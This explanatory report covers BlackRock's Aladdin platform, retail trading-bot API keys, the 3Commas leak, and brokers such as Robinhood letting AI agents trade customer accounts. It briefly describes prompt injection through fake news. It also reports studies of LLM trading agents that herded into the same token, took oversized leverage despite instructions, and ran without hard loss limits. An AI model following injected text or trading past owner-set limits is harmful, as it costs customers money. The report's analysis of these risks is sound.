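Suppose a pension fund uses Aladdin for a portfolio of $600 million in bonds and $400 million in shares. Clients set the system up differently, so the steps below describe a typical arrangement. The numbers are invented.

Aladdin first gathers the fund's holdings, checks them against the records of the custodian (the bank that holds the securities), and adds prices and the terms of each bond. If two records disagree, a staff member has to find out why, because even a good model will estimate risk incorrectly if the holdings are wrong.

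The system then breaks each holding down into the things that move its price, such as interest rates or a company's credit. If the fund's bonds lose about 7% when interest rates rise by one percentage point, the fund loses $42 million. If shares also fall 20%, it loses another $80 million, for a total loss of $122 million, or 12.2%. These calculations run automatically, but the result goes to a portfolio manager, who decides whether to act on it.

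Say she decides to buy $8 million of one company's bonds. Before the order goes out, Aladdin checks it against the mandate, the written rules for how the fund may invest. If the mandate caps any one company at 3% of the portfolio and the fund already holds $25 million of that company's bonds, the purchase would raise the holding to 3.3%, so the system blocks it. An order for $5 million would pass.

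The order then goes to a trader, who picks a broker, a trading platform or an execution algorithm. Some clients write rules that send small, routine orders without a trader. Clients can also use other companies' tools at this step. For example, Adroit Trading Technologies (2026) announced in September that clients of both companies could use its execution software from within Aladdin. After the trade, Aladdin updates the holdings and passes the details to the firms that settle it.

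| Step | What the system does by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather holdings | Collects and matches records | Resolve mismatches |
| Estimate risk | Runs models and scenarios | Choose scenarios and limits, and decide whether to act |
| Check the mandate | Blocks or flags orders that break a rule | Write the rules, and may release a flagged order |
| Route the order | Sends it on, sometimes without a trader | Choose where most orders go |
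| Record the trade | Updates holdings and notifies other firms | Deal with trades that fail |

The risk step only gives people information, while the mandate check can stop a trade without human approval. None of the steps determines what the fund should own, so headlines about trillions of dollars "managed by Aladdin" describe money that people manage with Aladdin's help.

### Assets, clients and revenue

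According to Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)*, the platform handled about $11 trillion in 2013, or 7% of the world's financial assets, and $21.6 trillion in 2020. The 2020 figure, still the one most often repeated, came from the *Financial Times*, which added up the assets of only about a third of Aladdin's 240 clients, so the true total was probably higher.

The latest figure for assets managed on Aladdin is about $25 trillion, which BlackRock reported by December 2025, according to Wikipedia. That looks low, because a partial count almost six years earlier came to $21.6 trillion and share prices rose a great deal in between. The two figures probably count different things. In its annual filing for 2025, BlackRock describes Aladdin by its revenue and contracts and gives no asset total, so the $25 trillion is a second-hand estimate.

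BlackRock's own assets, many of them in index funds, were $14.0 trillion at the end of 2025. If all of that was on Aladdin, outside clients accounted for about $11 trillion of the platform's $25 trillion. The same calculation gives about $7 trillion in outside clients' assets for 2013. By these rough figures, BlackRock's own growth accounts for about 70% of the increase in the platform's total since then.

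BlackRock says the clients of its technology business include asset managers, insurers, wealth managers, pension funds, banks, corporations and official institutions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that Vanguard and State Street's fund arm, BlackRock's largest rivals, used Aladdin too. Most positions on the platform are bonds.

BlackRock's technology and subscription revenue rose 24%, from $1,603 million in 2024 to $1,981 million in 2025, according to its accounts. That was about 8% of the company's 2025 revenue. Some of the rise came from Preqin, a data company that BlackRock bought in March 2025. Without Preqin, the annual value of BlackRock's technology contracts grew 16%. In the second quarter of 2026, technology revenue was $67 million higher than a year earlier (Private Banker International).

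Aladdin brings in most of this revenue, so outside clients paid between $1 billion and $2 billion for it in 2025. On $11 trillion, that is one or two cents a year for every $100. Few investors could build a comparable system for that price, which helps explain why so many share one.

### An outage or an error that reaches many firms

If Aladdin stopped working for a day, clients would keep what they owned, because the system wouldn't be sending orders they hadn't placed. But they might not be able to see their current risk, send orders or check them against their mandates. This would be a nuisance in a quiet week, but much more serious for a fund that had to sell bonds that afternoon to meet a margin call.

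In its filing, BlackRock acknowledges several ways such a failure could happen. Aladdin relies on other companies for cloud hosting and data, and BlackRock often updates the platform "on accelerated timeframes".

Other shared systems have failed in this way. In April 2015 an outage of Bloomberg's terminals led the British government's debt office to postpone a £3 billion sale of short-term debt. In January 2023 criminals hacked ION, whose software processes futures trades for many brokers. Some of those brokers had to process trades by hand, and the CFTC's weekly report on traders' positions was late for weeks. Both disruptions were costly, but neither caused a market crash.

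EU figures also suggest that most failures stay manageable. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with an outside provider (Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*). Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. But most reports came from lenders and payment firms, so the figures are a weak guide to what would happen if a large investment platform failed.

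An undetected error could do more harm than an outage, because users would keep acting on wrong figures. If a faulty data feed halved the calculated interest-rate sensitivity of a pension fund's bonds, the estimated loss from a one-point rise in rates would drop from $42 million to $21 million. The fund's manager might then buy more bonds because the fund would seem to have room for more risk. Every other client using the same feed would also see its risk understated.

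In 2007, the quantitative manager AXA Rosenberg introduced a coding error that switched off part of its risk model. The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them $217 million, according to the SEC, which charged the firm in 2011 with concealing it. On a shared platform, such a mistake could spread across many managers, though one correction would fix it for all of them. A large supplier with many demanding clients may also find errors sooner than a small firm working alone.

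### The same model and the same trade

The other worry about concentration is that funds sharing a risk model may all sell at once, even when the model works as intended. Suppose 100 funds with $1 billion each hold half their money in corporate bonds and half in cash, and each has promised to keep its estimated volatility at or below 3% a year. Their shared model puts the bonds' volatility at 6%, so every fund is at its limit. After a bad month the estimate rises to 7.5%, which raises each fund's volatility to 3.75%, and its manager has to cut the bonds from 50% of the fund to 40%. Together the funds sell $10 billion of similar bonds, which may lower prices enough to raise the estimate again.

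This differs from herding among trading programs because a person at each fund decides to sell. She may think the bonds are cheap, but she has little choice if the model's risk estimate exceeds her limit.

Aladdin's defenders reply that clients set their own assumptions, and BlackRock stresses that they can connect their own tools to the platform. In the same example, if half the funds had set their limit at 4%, they wouldn't have had to sell, and total sales would have been $5 billion. Defenders also point to rival systems, such as Bloomberg's, MSCI's, SimCorp's and State Street's Charles River. Sales would also have been $5 billion if half the funds had used a rival whose estimate stayed at 6%.

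Rivals protect the market less than their number suggests, though. Most risk models are fitted to the same past prices, so a bad month tends to raise all their risk estimates. A market with five suppliers could still produce much of the $10 billion sale. Rivals also don't help much in an outage, because a client can't move its whole portfolio to another system in an afternoon.

Another reply is that better risk measurement prevents crises. A manager who learns in a calm month that she could lose 12.2% can reduce her risk gradually, before everyone else wants to sell. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired BlackRock to help value and manage mortgage assets from Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG, partly because few firms could do the job. But Credit Suisse's systems showed that Archegos was far over its limits months before it collapsed, and the bank's managers didn't act.

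The best-known evidence on common risk models comes from banks and simulations. In a 2004 study, Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand simulated a market in which traders had to keep their estimated risk under a cap. Prices were lower and more volatile than without the cap. Philippe Jorion examined US banks' trading revenues after the banks had adopted similar risk measures and found a fair amount of diversity between them, which counts against the idea that a common method makes everyone trade alike. But these banks used one general method to build their own models, so the result is weaker evidence about investors who share the model itself.

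Researchers could test directly whether Aladdin leads investors to trade alike by comparing investors' trades before and after they joined with the trades of similar investors who didn't. They could attempt this for shares, because large US managers disclose their share holdings every quarter and some Aladdin contracts are public. It would be much harder for bonds, which make up most of the platform and are mostly left out of those disclosures. Real failures of similar systems support the worry about outages, but for now the worry about common trades rests mainly on a plausible mechanism.

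### Rules for critical technology providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for financial firms' technology and lets supervisors directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors first collect the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then consider how much harm a failure would cause, how many firms depend on the supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. A supplier has six weeks to object.

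On 18 November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 companies as critical technology providers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Most are cloud, telecoms and software firms such as Amazon, Google and SAP. The list also includes Bloomberg and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group, but not BlackRock. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *DORA* (2025) that some unlisted providers arguably meet the criteria. The total was still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

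An exemption may explain BlackRock's absence. DORA excludes financial firms that provide technology services to other financial firms, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* BlackRock's European fund companies are financial firms, but whether the exemption covers Aladdin may depend on which part of the group signs the contracts. BlackRock still warned in its 2025 filing that DORA might subject Aladdin to additional oversight.

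The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". On 10 July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). BlackRock isn't among them, but the Treasury can add others without a legal limit on the number. Designated firms must test their resilience and report serious incidents, though the rules cover only the services that matter to the whole financial system.

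The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US federal regulators, can designate a large non-bank firm for supervision by the Federal Reserve, but it has never designated BlackRock. In December 2014 the Council asked for public comment on the risks that arise when many asset managers depend on a few outside firms for services such as pricing and portfolio risk management. In 2021 Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said she preferred to look at risky activities rather than designate individual asset managers. In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring investment advisers to vet and monitor companies that do core work for them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. BlackRock reports that the Council now plans to review its guidance on designation.

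These technology rules all aim to keep services running. A resilience test would show whether Aladdin could recover from a cyberattack, but not whether its risk estimates would lead 100 funds to sell the same bonds. In 2020 BlackRock chose Microsoft to host Aladdin on its cloud. Microsoft falls under both the EU and UK regimes, so supervisors can inspect some of the computers Aladdin runs on more directly than Aladdin itself.

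### Copilot, Asimov and approval

BlackRock has added generative AI to this work. Around the start of 2024 it introduced Aladdin Copilot, an assistant inside the platform that answers questions in plain language. The pension fund's manager could ask which of her holdings would lose most if interest rates rose. In June 2025 BlackRock described Asimov, a research system for its own stock pickers. Its AI agents read research notes, company filings and e-mails overnight and prepare findings for the morning.

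On those descriptions, both tools can search and summarise without approval, while people make the investment decisions. BlackRock didn't say which other actions would need a person's consent. In *Aladdin Client Forum*, a 2026 promotional page, it promises a platform where AI, governance and "human judgment" share a foundation, but this promise doesn't establish who may approve a trade.

Copilot can't trade, but its errors can still lead to bad trades. BlackRock warns in its filing that generative AI may produce content that "appears correct but is factually inaccurate or flawed". If Copilot wrongly described the manager's bonds as barely sensitive to interest rates, she might buy more of them, and the mandate check would pass any order within her limits. If Copilot could also draft the order, she would have one less chance to notice the mistake.

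In a statement of 31 July 2026, EU supervisors set out how financial firms should manage the technology risks of the most advanced AI models, including those inside services they buy (Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*). The statement puts no new legal duties on the suppliers. In December, officials discussing DORA in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Unless EU supervisors also designate BlackRock for oversight, they could end up overseeing the developer of a model that answers an Aladdin client's questions, but not the company that runs Aladdin.

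## Retail trading bots, exchange keys and AI agents in brokerage accounts

Private investors who want a program to trade for them often just give it an API key, a credential that lets the program use their account. This involves less oversight than when a pension fund rents Aladdin, since the fund signs a contract with BlackRock and employs people who check its orders. Cryptocurrency traders have given API keys to bots for years, mostly bots that follow fixed rules, such as buying a coin whenever it falls 5%. In 2026 some brokers also began letting customers give AI agents access to their accounts.

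### What an API key permits

An exchange key usually has two parts. One identifies the account, and the other is a secret that the program uses to sign each request. The exchange can't tell who is using the secret, so anyone who copies both parts can do whatever the owner permitted when she created the key.

| Permission | What the program can do | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See balances, holdings and past trades | Learn how much the owner has |
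| Trade | Place and cancel orders | Make bad trades with her money |
| Withdraw | Send coins or cash out of the account | Take everything |

A trading bot needs to read account data and place trades but almost never needs to withdraw funds, so careful owners leave the withdrawal permission off its exchange key. They can also give the exchange a list of allowed internet addresses, and the exchange will reject requests made with the key from any other address. Many crypto exchanges offer a separate allow-list of withdrawal addresses, which limits where coins can be sent.

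An allow-list of internet addresses stops a thief who has copied the key onto his own computer, but not one who has broken into the bot company's servers, because those orders come from an approved address.

An owner who suspects a problem can revoke the program's exchange key to end its access to the account. This doesn't reverse any trades, and open orders may stay in the order book until the owner cancels them.

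### Why a trade-only key can still cost money

A thief with a trade-only key can't withdraw the money, but he can make the account overpay an accomplice. Suppose a coin that few people trade normally costs $1. The thief makes the victim's account buy $10,000 of it from the accomplice at $1.50. The victim ends up with coins worth about $6,700, and the accomplice gains the other $3,300. The exchange accepts the order because both the order and the key are valid.

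The owner can also lose money without theft, for example if a faulty bot keeps buying and selling and pays a fee each time.

These losses are possible because permissions usually limit what a program may do, not how much it may lose. The simplest remedy is to open a second account, put in only money the owner can afford to lose, and create the key there.

### The 3Commas leak

3Commas, a company whose bots trade on many crypto exchanges, kept its customers' keys on its own systems. In October 2022, customers of the exchange FTX found that their accounts had traded an obscure coin without their instruction. 3Commas and FTX said that thieves had collected the keys through fake copies of the 3Commas website. FTX, which collapsed the next month, offered the victims about $6 million.

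Customers of other exchanges then reported similar trades. Some said they had never visited a fake site, but 3Commas kept blaming phishing. On 28 December an anonymous person published about 10,000 keys and claimed to have 100,000. The company's chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, confirmed the data were genuine and asked Binance, KuCoin and other exchanges to revoke every key connected to 3Commas. Estimates of customers' losses ranged from about $15 million to more than $20 million.

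Revoking the keys stopped further thefts but didn't return any money. The leak also settled the argument over blame, since customers could have kept their own computers secure and still lost money. Customers who give a bot company their keys depend on its security as well as the exchange's, and a company that holds thousands of keys is an attractive target for thieves.

### Warnings in the US and rules in India

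The CFTC warned the public in January 2024 that AI wouldn't turn trading bots into "money machines". The advisory was mainly about fraudsters who used excitement over AI to promise high or guaranteed returns. The agency had won a similar case in 2023, when a US court ordered Cornelius Steynberg, a South African, to repay over $1.7 billion. He had collected more than 29,000 bitcoin from people who believed a bot was trading for them. The advisory may have made some savers more careful, but it placed no new duties on firms that sell bots or on exchanges that issue keys.

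India changed its rules. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, issued a circular on retail algorithms in February 2025, and after several delays it applied in full from April 2026. Many Indian brokers already let customers trade by API, but the exchanges couldn't easily tell a customer's program from the customer. The new rules cover the key, the order and the seller of the algorithm:

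| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keys | Each key belongs to one customer and works only from fixed internet addresses registered with the broker |
| Orders | Algorithmic orders carry an identifying tag, and an exchange can shut off one algorithm |
| Customers' own programs | Customers must register them with the exchange if they send more than ten orders a second |
| Sellers of algorithms | They must sign up with the exchange, and those that keep their logic secret must also register as research analysts |
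| Brokers | They are responsible for the algorithms they offer and for handling complaints |

The fixed addresses would have made many of the leaked 3Commas keys useless to anyone who downloaded them. They may also make it harder for Indians to use AI agents, because an agent that runs in an AI company's data centre sends requests from addresses the customer doesn't control. The threshold of ten orders a second is very high for an individual. A program sending nine a second would place more than 200,000 orders in a 6¼-hour Indian trading day without needing its own registration.

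### Robinhood opens accounts to agents

The broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents on 27 May 2026. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI system use outside services. Like an API key, the connection gives a program defined permissions.

A Robinhood customer can connect an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude and open a separate account for it. The agent can use only the money she puts in that account (Robinhood, 2026). She gets a notice of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, at launch the agent could place only long orders in shares and had no margin, so it couldn't bet on falling prices or borrow to buy more.

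Suppose a customer has $30,000 in her main account and puts $2,000 in the agent's. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample instruction to buy $100 of a share every time it falls 2% or more in a day. If the share fell 2% on each of the next 20 trading days, the agent would follow the instruction exactly and spend the whole $2,000 on shares worth about $1,660. It would then have no cash left to buy more, and the money in her main account would be untouched.

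The separate account limits her trading losses but not how much of her data the agent can see. According to the same help page, the agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all her Robinhood accounts. In this example, the AI company would receive details of $32,000 of investments so that its agent could trade $2,000.

In late September Robinhood added Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app and need no technical setup. Customers could choose from OpenAI and Anthropic models and limit how much the agent trades at a time, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Agents can also trade options and crypto, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. They can't transfer, lend or stake crypto, according to iProUP's *Bróker global habilita agentes de IA que pueden operar e invertir*, so a misled agent can't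 simply send a customer's coins to a stranger. But options make the separate account a weaker cap on losses, because Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

### Approvals and how to stop an agent

Roberts describes the approval setting as something customers can opt for, but *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for the in-app agents, describes approvals as "turned on by default". Approvals for outside agents were still rolling out, according to Finder, so a customer who connects her own agent may have less protection than one who uses the app's.

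Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before release, gives the most detail on what happens when approvals are off, though the customer terms may differ. Under the test terms, an employee could set up automations that ran as often as every minute. With approvals off, these could keep placing trades until the employee paused or deleted them. Pausing the agent stopped new instructions but didn't cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

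Disconnecting an AI agent from a brokerage account stops it from sending new orders but, unlike a trading firm's kill switch, does not cancel the orders already open. Suppose an agent has sent ten orders to buy $200 of shares each, priced slightly below the market, and the customer disconnects it because she has read bad news. If the price then falls, all ten orders may trade, and she will own $2,000 of shares she was trying to avoid, unless she has cancelled the orders herself.

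Approvals work best for agents that trade rarely. If an automation sends 30 approval requests a day, the customer may tap through them, as Citigroup's trader did with the pop-up warnings, or turn approvals off.

### How much customers use the agents

More than 70,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by July, and more than 150,000 by late September. The later figure is still only about one in 190 of the 28.7 million funded customers Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September.

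Roberts also writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those were trades, they would average only about $510 each even if agents had done all of the $15.4 billion of share trading on Robinhood on an average day that month. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the 30 million as uses of Robinhood's tools, which fits better and would include looking up a price or a balance. That is about 200 uses a day for each account, and nobody has published what share of them were orders.

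Robinhood offers one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026 and charges for others by the amount of text they process. Its executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions, but it might not be for a small account whose agent checks the market constantly. If each check cost one cent, an agent that ran every minute of the regular session would cost $3.90 a day, or about $975 a year, which is nearly half of the $2,000 account in the example.

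### Other brokers and banks

Public, a smaller American brokerage, began offering agents to some customers two months before Robinhood. According to Public (2026), the agents follow instructions that customers write in plain English, such as buying options if an index fund drops more than 1% in the first half-hour. The software asks follow-up questions and drafts a workflow. The customer approves the whole workflow once, and it then runs without further approval. These agents resemble traditional rule-following bots more than an AI that picks its own trades, which should make their behaviour easier to predict.

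Public's agents can also move money, for example by investing any money above $20,000 in a checking account. If a customer's account allows margin, the agents use it by default, according to Public's *Agents money, risk and rules*. The customer can turn margin off for each agent, but if she doesn't notice the setting, her agent may trade with borrowed money.

| | Robinhood, outside agents | Robinhood Agents | Public's agents |
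|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the AI | Customer | Customer, from Robinhood's list | Public |
| Money the agent can use | Separate account that the customer funds | Separate account that the customer funds | Customer's Public account, with margin by default if it has it |
| Approval of trades | Still rolling out | On by default, and the customer can turn it off | Customer approves the workflow, not each trade |
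| Can it move money out? | No | No | Yes, if the customer's instructions include it |
| How to stop it | Disconnect it | Pause or disconnect it | Pause, stop or edit it |
| Who bears the losses | Customer | Customer | Customer |

eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect outside agents through MCP, according to Roberts, and in November Coinbase brought trading to ChatGPT (a Benzinga report). In May, OpenAI's own financial features for ChatGPT could only analyse a user's accounts, as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes.

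Some of the largest firms have refused to go this far. Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks agents that log in as its customers. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank wouldn't let just any outside agent into its systems. He also warned customers who give agents access that "there's a liability transfer" (Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*).

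Giving an agent a key or an MCP connection can be safer than giving it a customer's password, because a key or connection can limit what the agent does. An agent that logs in with the password can do anything the customer can, including transferring money out of the account. Schwab plans an MCP connection that could let outside agents read balances and research but not move money.

The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. Pan reports that Torsten Sløk, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned of an "agentic bank run" in which AI assistants move idle cash to wherever it earns most. A household with $20,000 in an average checking account earns about $20 a year at 0.1%, but would earn $800 at 4%. Wells Fargo's chief executive called the fear "completely overdone", because customers can already move their money online and mostly don't.

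### Who answers for an agent's trades

Robinhood's terms put the whole risk on the customer. The company says it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and it told Roberts that a suggestion from an agent is like one from the internet or a friend.

The comparison works for a simple instruction such as buying $200 of Ford, where the decision is plainly the customer's. It works less well for another of Robinhood's sample instructions, which asks the agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent then picks the shares and, with approvals off, buys them, which a friend normally can't do. When Robinhood itself manages a customer's portfolio, it does so through a registered investment adviser, which has a legal duty to act in her interest. An agent could buy her the same portfolio without anyone clearly owing her that duty.

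LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes it as unsettled who the adviser would be if an agent's output counts as investment advice. It could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. The article also describes it as unsettled whether firms that enable trading by agents count as brokers. Robinhood is already a registered broker, so the broker question matters more for AI developers.

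FINRA discussed AI agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed what the user intended, leak data or make decisions that are hard to trace. For agents that can trade, it recommended a narrow scope, limited permissions, a record of every action and "explicit human checkpoints before execution", in the words of Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

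Robinhood's separate account and activity feed fit those recommendations, but a customer who turns approvals off removes the checkpoint. It's also unclear how far the recommendations apply to these agents, because FINRA wrote them for brokers that use agents in their own business, and Robinhood describes these agents as third-party tools that customers choose to connect. That description is less convincing for Robinhood Agents, since Robinhood selects the models and builds the tools around them.

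On 23 June 2026 House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading and requested answers by 31 July. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of prompt-injection attacks, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a fake news story. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software.

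The SEC had published no reply by mid-August, and none seems to have appeared since. In October the head of its investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" over AI, since guidance might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis (2026), *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). That month Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). Both statements are about regulated firms using AI, so they don't settle who is responsible when a Robinhood customer's own agent misreads an instruction.

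Britain's FCA has been more specific. In November it told technology companies that they may need authorisation even if they call themselves technology providers, for instance if their agents give financial advice. It also asked financial firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how she can get help if it goes wrong (The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). These are expectations under existing law, and the FCA hasn't yet tested them in a published case against an agent's provider.

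### Customers' results so far

No broker or regulator seems to have published the returns of customers who use AI agents, and there seems to be no documented case of a brokerage agent causing a large loss. The in-app agents are only weeks old, and a customer who has accepted all the risk has little reason to report a bad trade. The 2025 tests of language models as traders are also a poor guide to customers' results, because no customer was giving the instructions.

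Robinhood's trading figures don't yet show a surge. Average daily share trading fell 4% in October, the first full month after the agents' launch, and crypto trading fell more. Market conditions could hide a modest increase from agents, whose trades the company doesn't report separately. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, expects agents to eventually generate "a large portion" of individual investors' volume, according to Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Says ‘Everyone’ Should Use This Method to Work*. Robinhood earns money when customers trade, so he has an interest in that forecast.

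More trading hasn't usually helped private investors. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied about 66,000 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Much of that gap came from commissions, which American brokers no longer charge on most share trades. In India, SEBI found that 93% of individuals who traded share derivatives lost money over the three years to March 2024, while large firms made most of their profits with algorithms.

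An agent might help such customers by sticking to a plan when they would panic or chase a rising share. It might also let them make more of the same trades, faster and overnight. Robinhood could begin to find out by comparing the returns of customers' agentic accounts with those of their other accounts. The comparison would be imperfect, because people may give an agent the money they're most willing to gamble with.

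## What algorithmic trading predicts about giving capital to general AI agents

Firms have delegated trading to narrow machines for about forty years. Their experience suggests five things to expect as people give more general AI agents money to manage, as a Robinhood customer does when she connects an agent to her account. For each, the table gives the trading evidence, the sign that would confirm it, and whether AI agents showed that sign in 2026.

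| Prediction | Evidence from trading | Confirming sign | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation starts where results are quick to measure | Programs took over market making, where a day's trades can reveal skill, long before learned models chose long-term holdings | Agents act alone first in tasks with fast results | Mixed |
| Approval of each act disappears before limits do | Market makers' staff set limits but don't approve individual quotes | Agents act without approval inside hard limits | Approval is going, but many agents have no hard limits |
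| Controls tighten after losses | Citigroup cut its order limits within two weeks of its $444 billion mistake | A new limit follows a particular loss | Not yet tested in brokerage accounts |
| Outsiders who bear the loss set the firmest caps | Lenders and clearing firms can refuse trades that a firm's own checks allow | Brokers, lenders or insurers limit agents more tightly than owners do | At some brokers |
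| Failures are shared | Similar funds lost money together in August 2007 | Agents with different owners make the same trade at once | Yes, among one large group of crypto agents |

### Fast results and missing limits

Trading firms mostly let AI work alone on lower-risk tasks such as research, and consumers mainly use agents for recommendations and complete their purchases themselves, as Breeden said in June. The value of research can take months to show, so firms may care more about how little a mistake costs than about how quickly they can measure the result. The trading record doesn't show which matters more, because the result of a single market-making trade is quick to measure and a mistake on one costs little.

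Some private users have had AI agents trade in fast markets from the start. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of AI agents that their own laboratory built and ran. In DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts. An AI agent traded the money in each account among 12 memecoins, which are joke currencies with little practical use. In DXAP, which started in June, agents traded perpetual futures, mostly with pretend money at live prices.

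DXAP's results were bad and quick to measure. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, compared with 50% for private traders on the exchange Hyperliquid. If the trades were independent, luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. No user was in profit by 12 July, but more than 100 agents were still trading a month later. Fast results may encourage people to try delegating but not make them stop when it goes badly, at least while most of the money is pretend.

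People are ceasing to approve individual trades, as the trading record predicts. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 AI systems for trading options, including eight interfaces that brokers offer to agents. Seventeen could trade with no mandatory human step. But only 10 of the 22 systems that could place orders enforced a limit outside the AI model, and only four calculated a trade's maximum loss and capped it before placing the order.

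Half of the 26 systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, could take positions with unlimited potential losses. Someone who sells a call option may have to deliver shares at a fixed price, so if she doesn't own them, her loss grows as the price rises. Traders often cap the risk of an option they sell by buying another one. In one of Wang and Saxena's examples, a pair of options can lose at most $400, but the same trade without the option bought for protection can lose $9,900.

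These counts are rough because Wang and Saxena scored only the safeguards they could find in public documents and code. Sixteen of the 26 systems were open-source projects, some with hardly any users. But trading firms also dropped human approval before they had adequate limits. Knight's router sent orders for years before the 2012 failure without human approval or a capital limit that could block them.

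The DXAP agents show why limits matter. The Avellaneda-Stoikov formula makes a market maker more cautious when volatility rises, but DXAP's agents typically used five times leverage regardless of volatility. From the calmest sixth of their trades to the most volatile sixth, price movements grew almost sixfold and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

The laboratory told the model to work out how far the price could move before the exchange would close its position, but this written reminder didn't help. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, yet took positions of the same size anyway. Those that stated it had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't. However, when owners specified the leverage they wanted as a number, agents followed it closely.

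Owners in both groups also set sliders for things like risk and trading frequency. DX Terminal Pro's software enforced the sliders even when an owner's written instructions pushed for more trading, while in DXAP the written instructions routinely overrode the frequency slider. Barton and colleagues conclude that the fix for oversized positions should be in the software that handles the order. The SEC's market access rule already requires brokers to put their financial checks there.

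### Who tightens the limits, and when

No large loss by a brokerage agent has been documented, so it's too early to know whether brokers would tighten their controls after one. For now, they are loosening them, as Robinhood did when it let agents trade options and crypto as well as shares. Citigroup and Credit Suisse also loosened controls before their losses. Citigroup's staff raised a price threshold during the pandemic, Credit Suisse's staff cut the margin the bank required from Archegos, and neither bank reversed its decision in time.

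Under Robinhood's terms, customers bear their agents' losses, so the broker has little reason to limit how badly an agent trades. But a broker has a reason to prevent losses larger than the account's value, because it may have to cover what the customer can't pay. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood's order tool for agents doesn't offer uncovered option sales, in which the seller has no offsetting position, and the broker Alpaca rejects them for everyone.

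The broker tastytrade lets agents make uncovered sales if the customer's account has permission for them. Each order first needs a code from a trial run, but the agent placing the order requests that code itself, so the trial run doesn't give anyone else a chance to object.

No insurer or lender seems to have published a limit specifically for AI agents. Breeden listed liability for agents' mistaken or fraudulent payments among the main issues for regulation and industry standards, and the British Treasury plans to consult on rules for such payments. Outsiders have little reason to set limits until they expect to pay for an agent's mistakes.

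### One token, 1,544 buyers

The strongest evidence that AI agents share failures comes from DX Terminal Pro. On 1 March, 1,544 of its 3,454 active vaults, or 45%, bought the same token within an hour. The vaults' holdings also became more alike over the 21 days, and only 16% of vaults finished in profit.

Some overlap was inevitable because every vault used the same AI model and chose from only 12 tokens. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same vaults, describes its evidence on herding as observational, so that evidence can't show whether the shared model, the owners' instructions or something else caused the rush.

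Barton and colleagues have better evidence for one shared cause in DXAP, where the software showed agents the three contracts that had risen most. Agents chose the third-ranked contract about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not shown, although market conditions for the two were almost identical. This resembles the worry about Aladdin, because users of a shared tool can make the same choice without copying one another.

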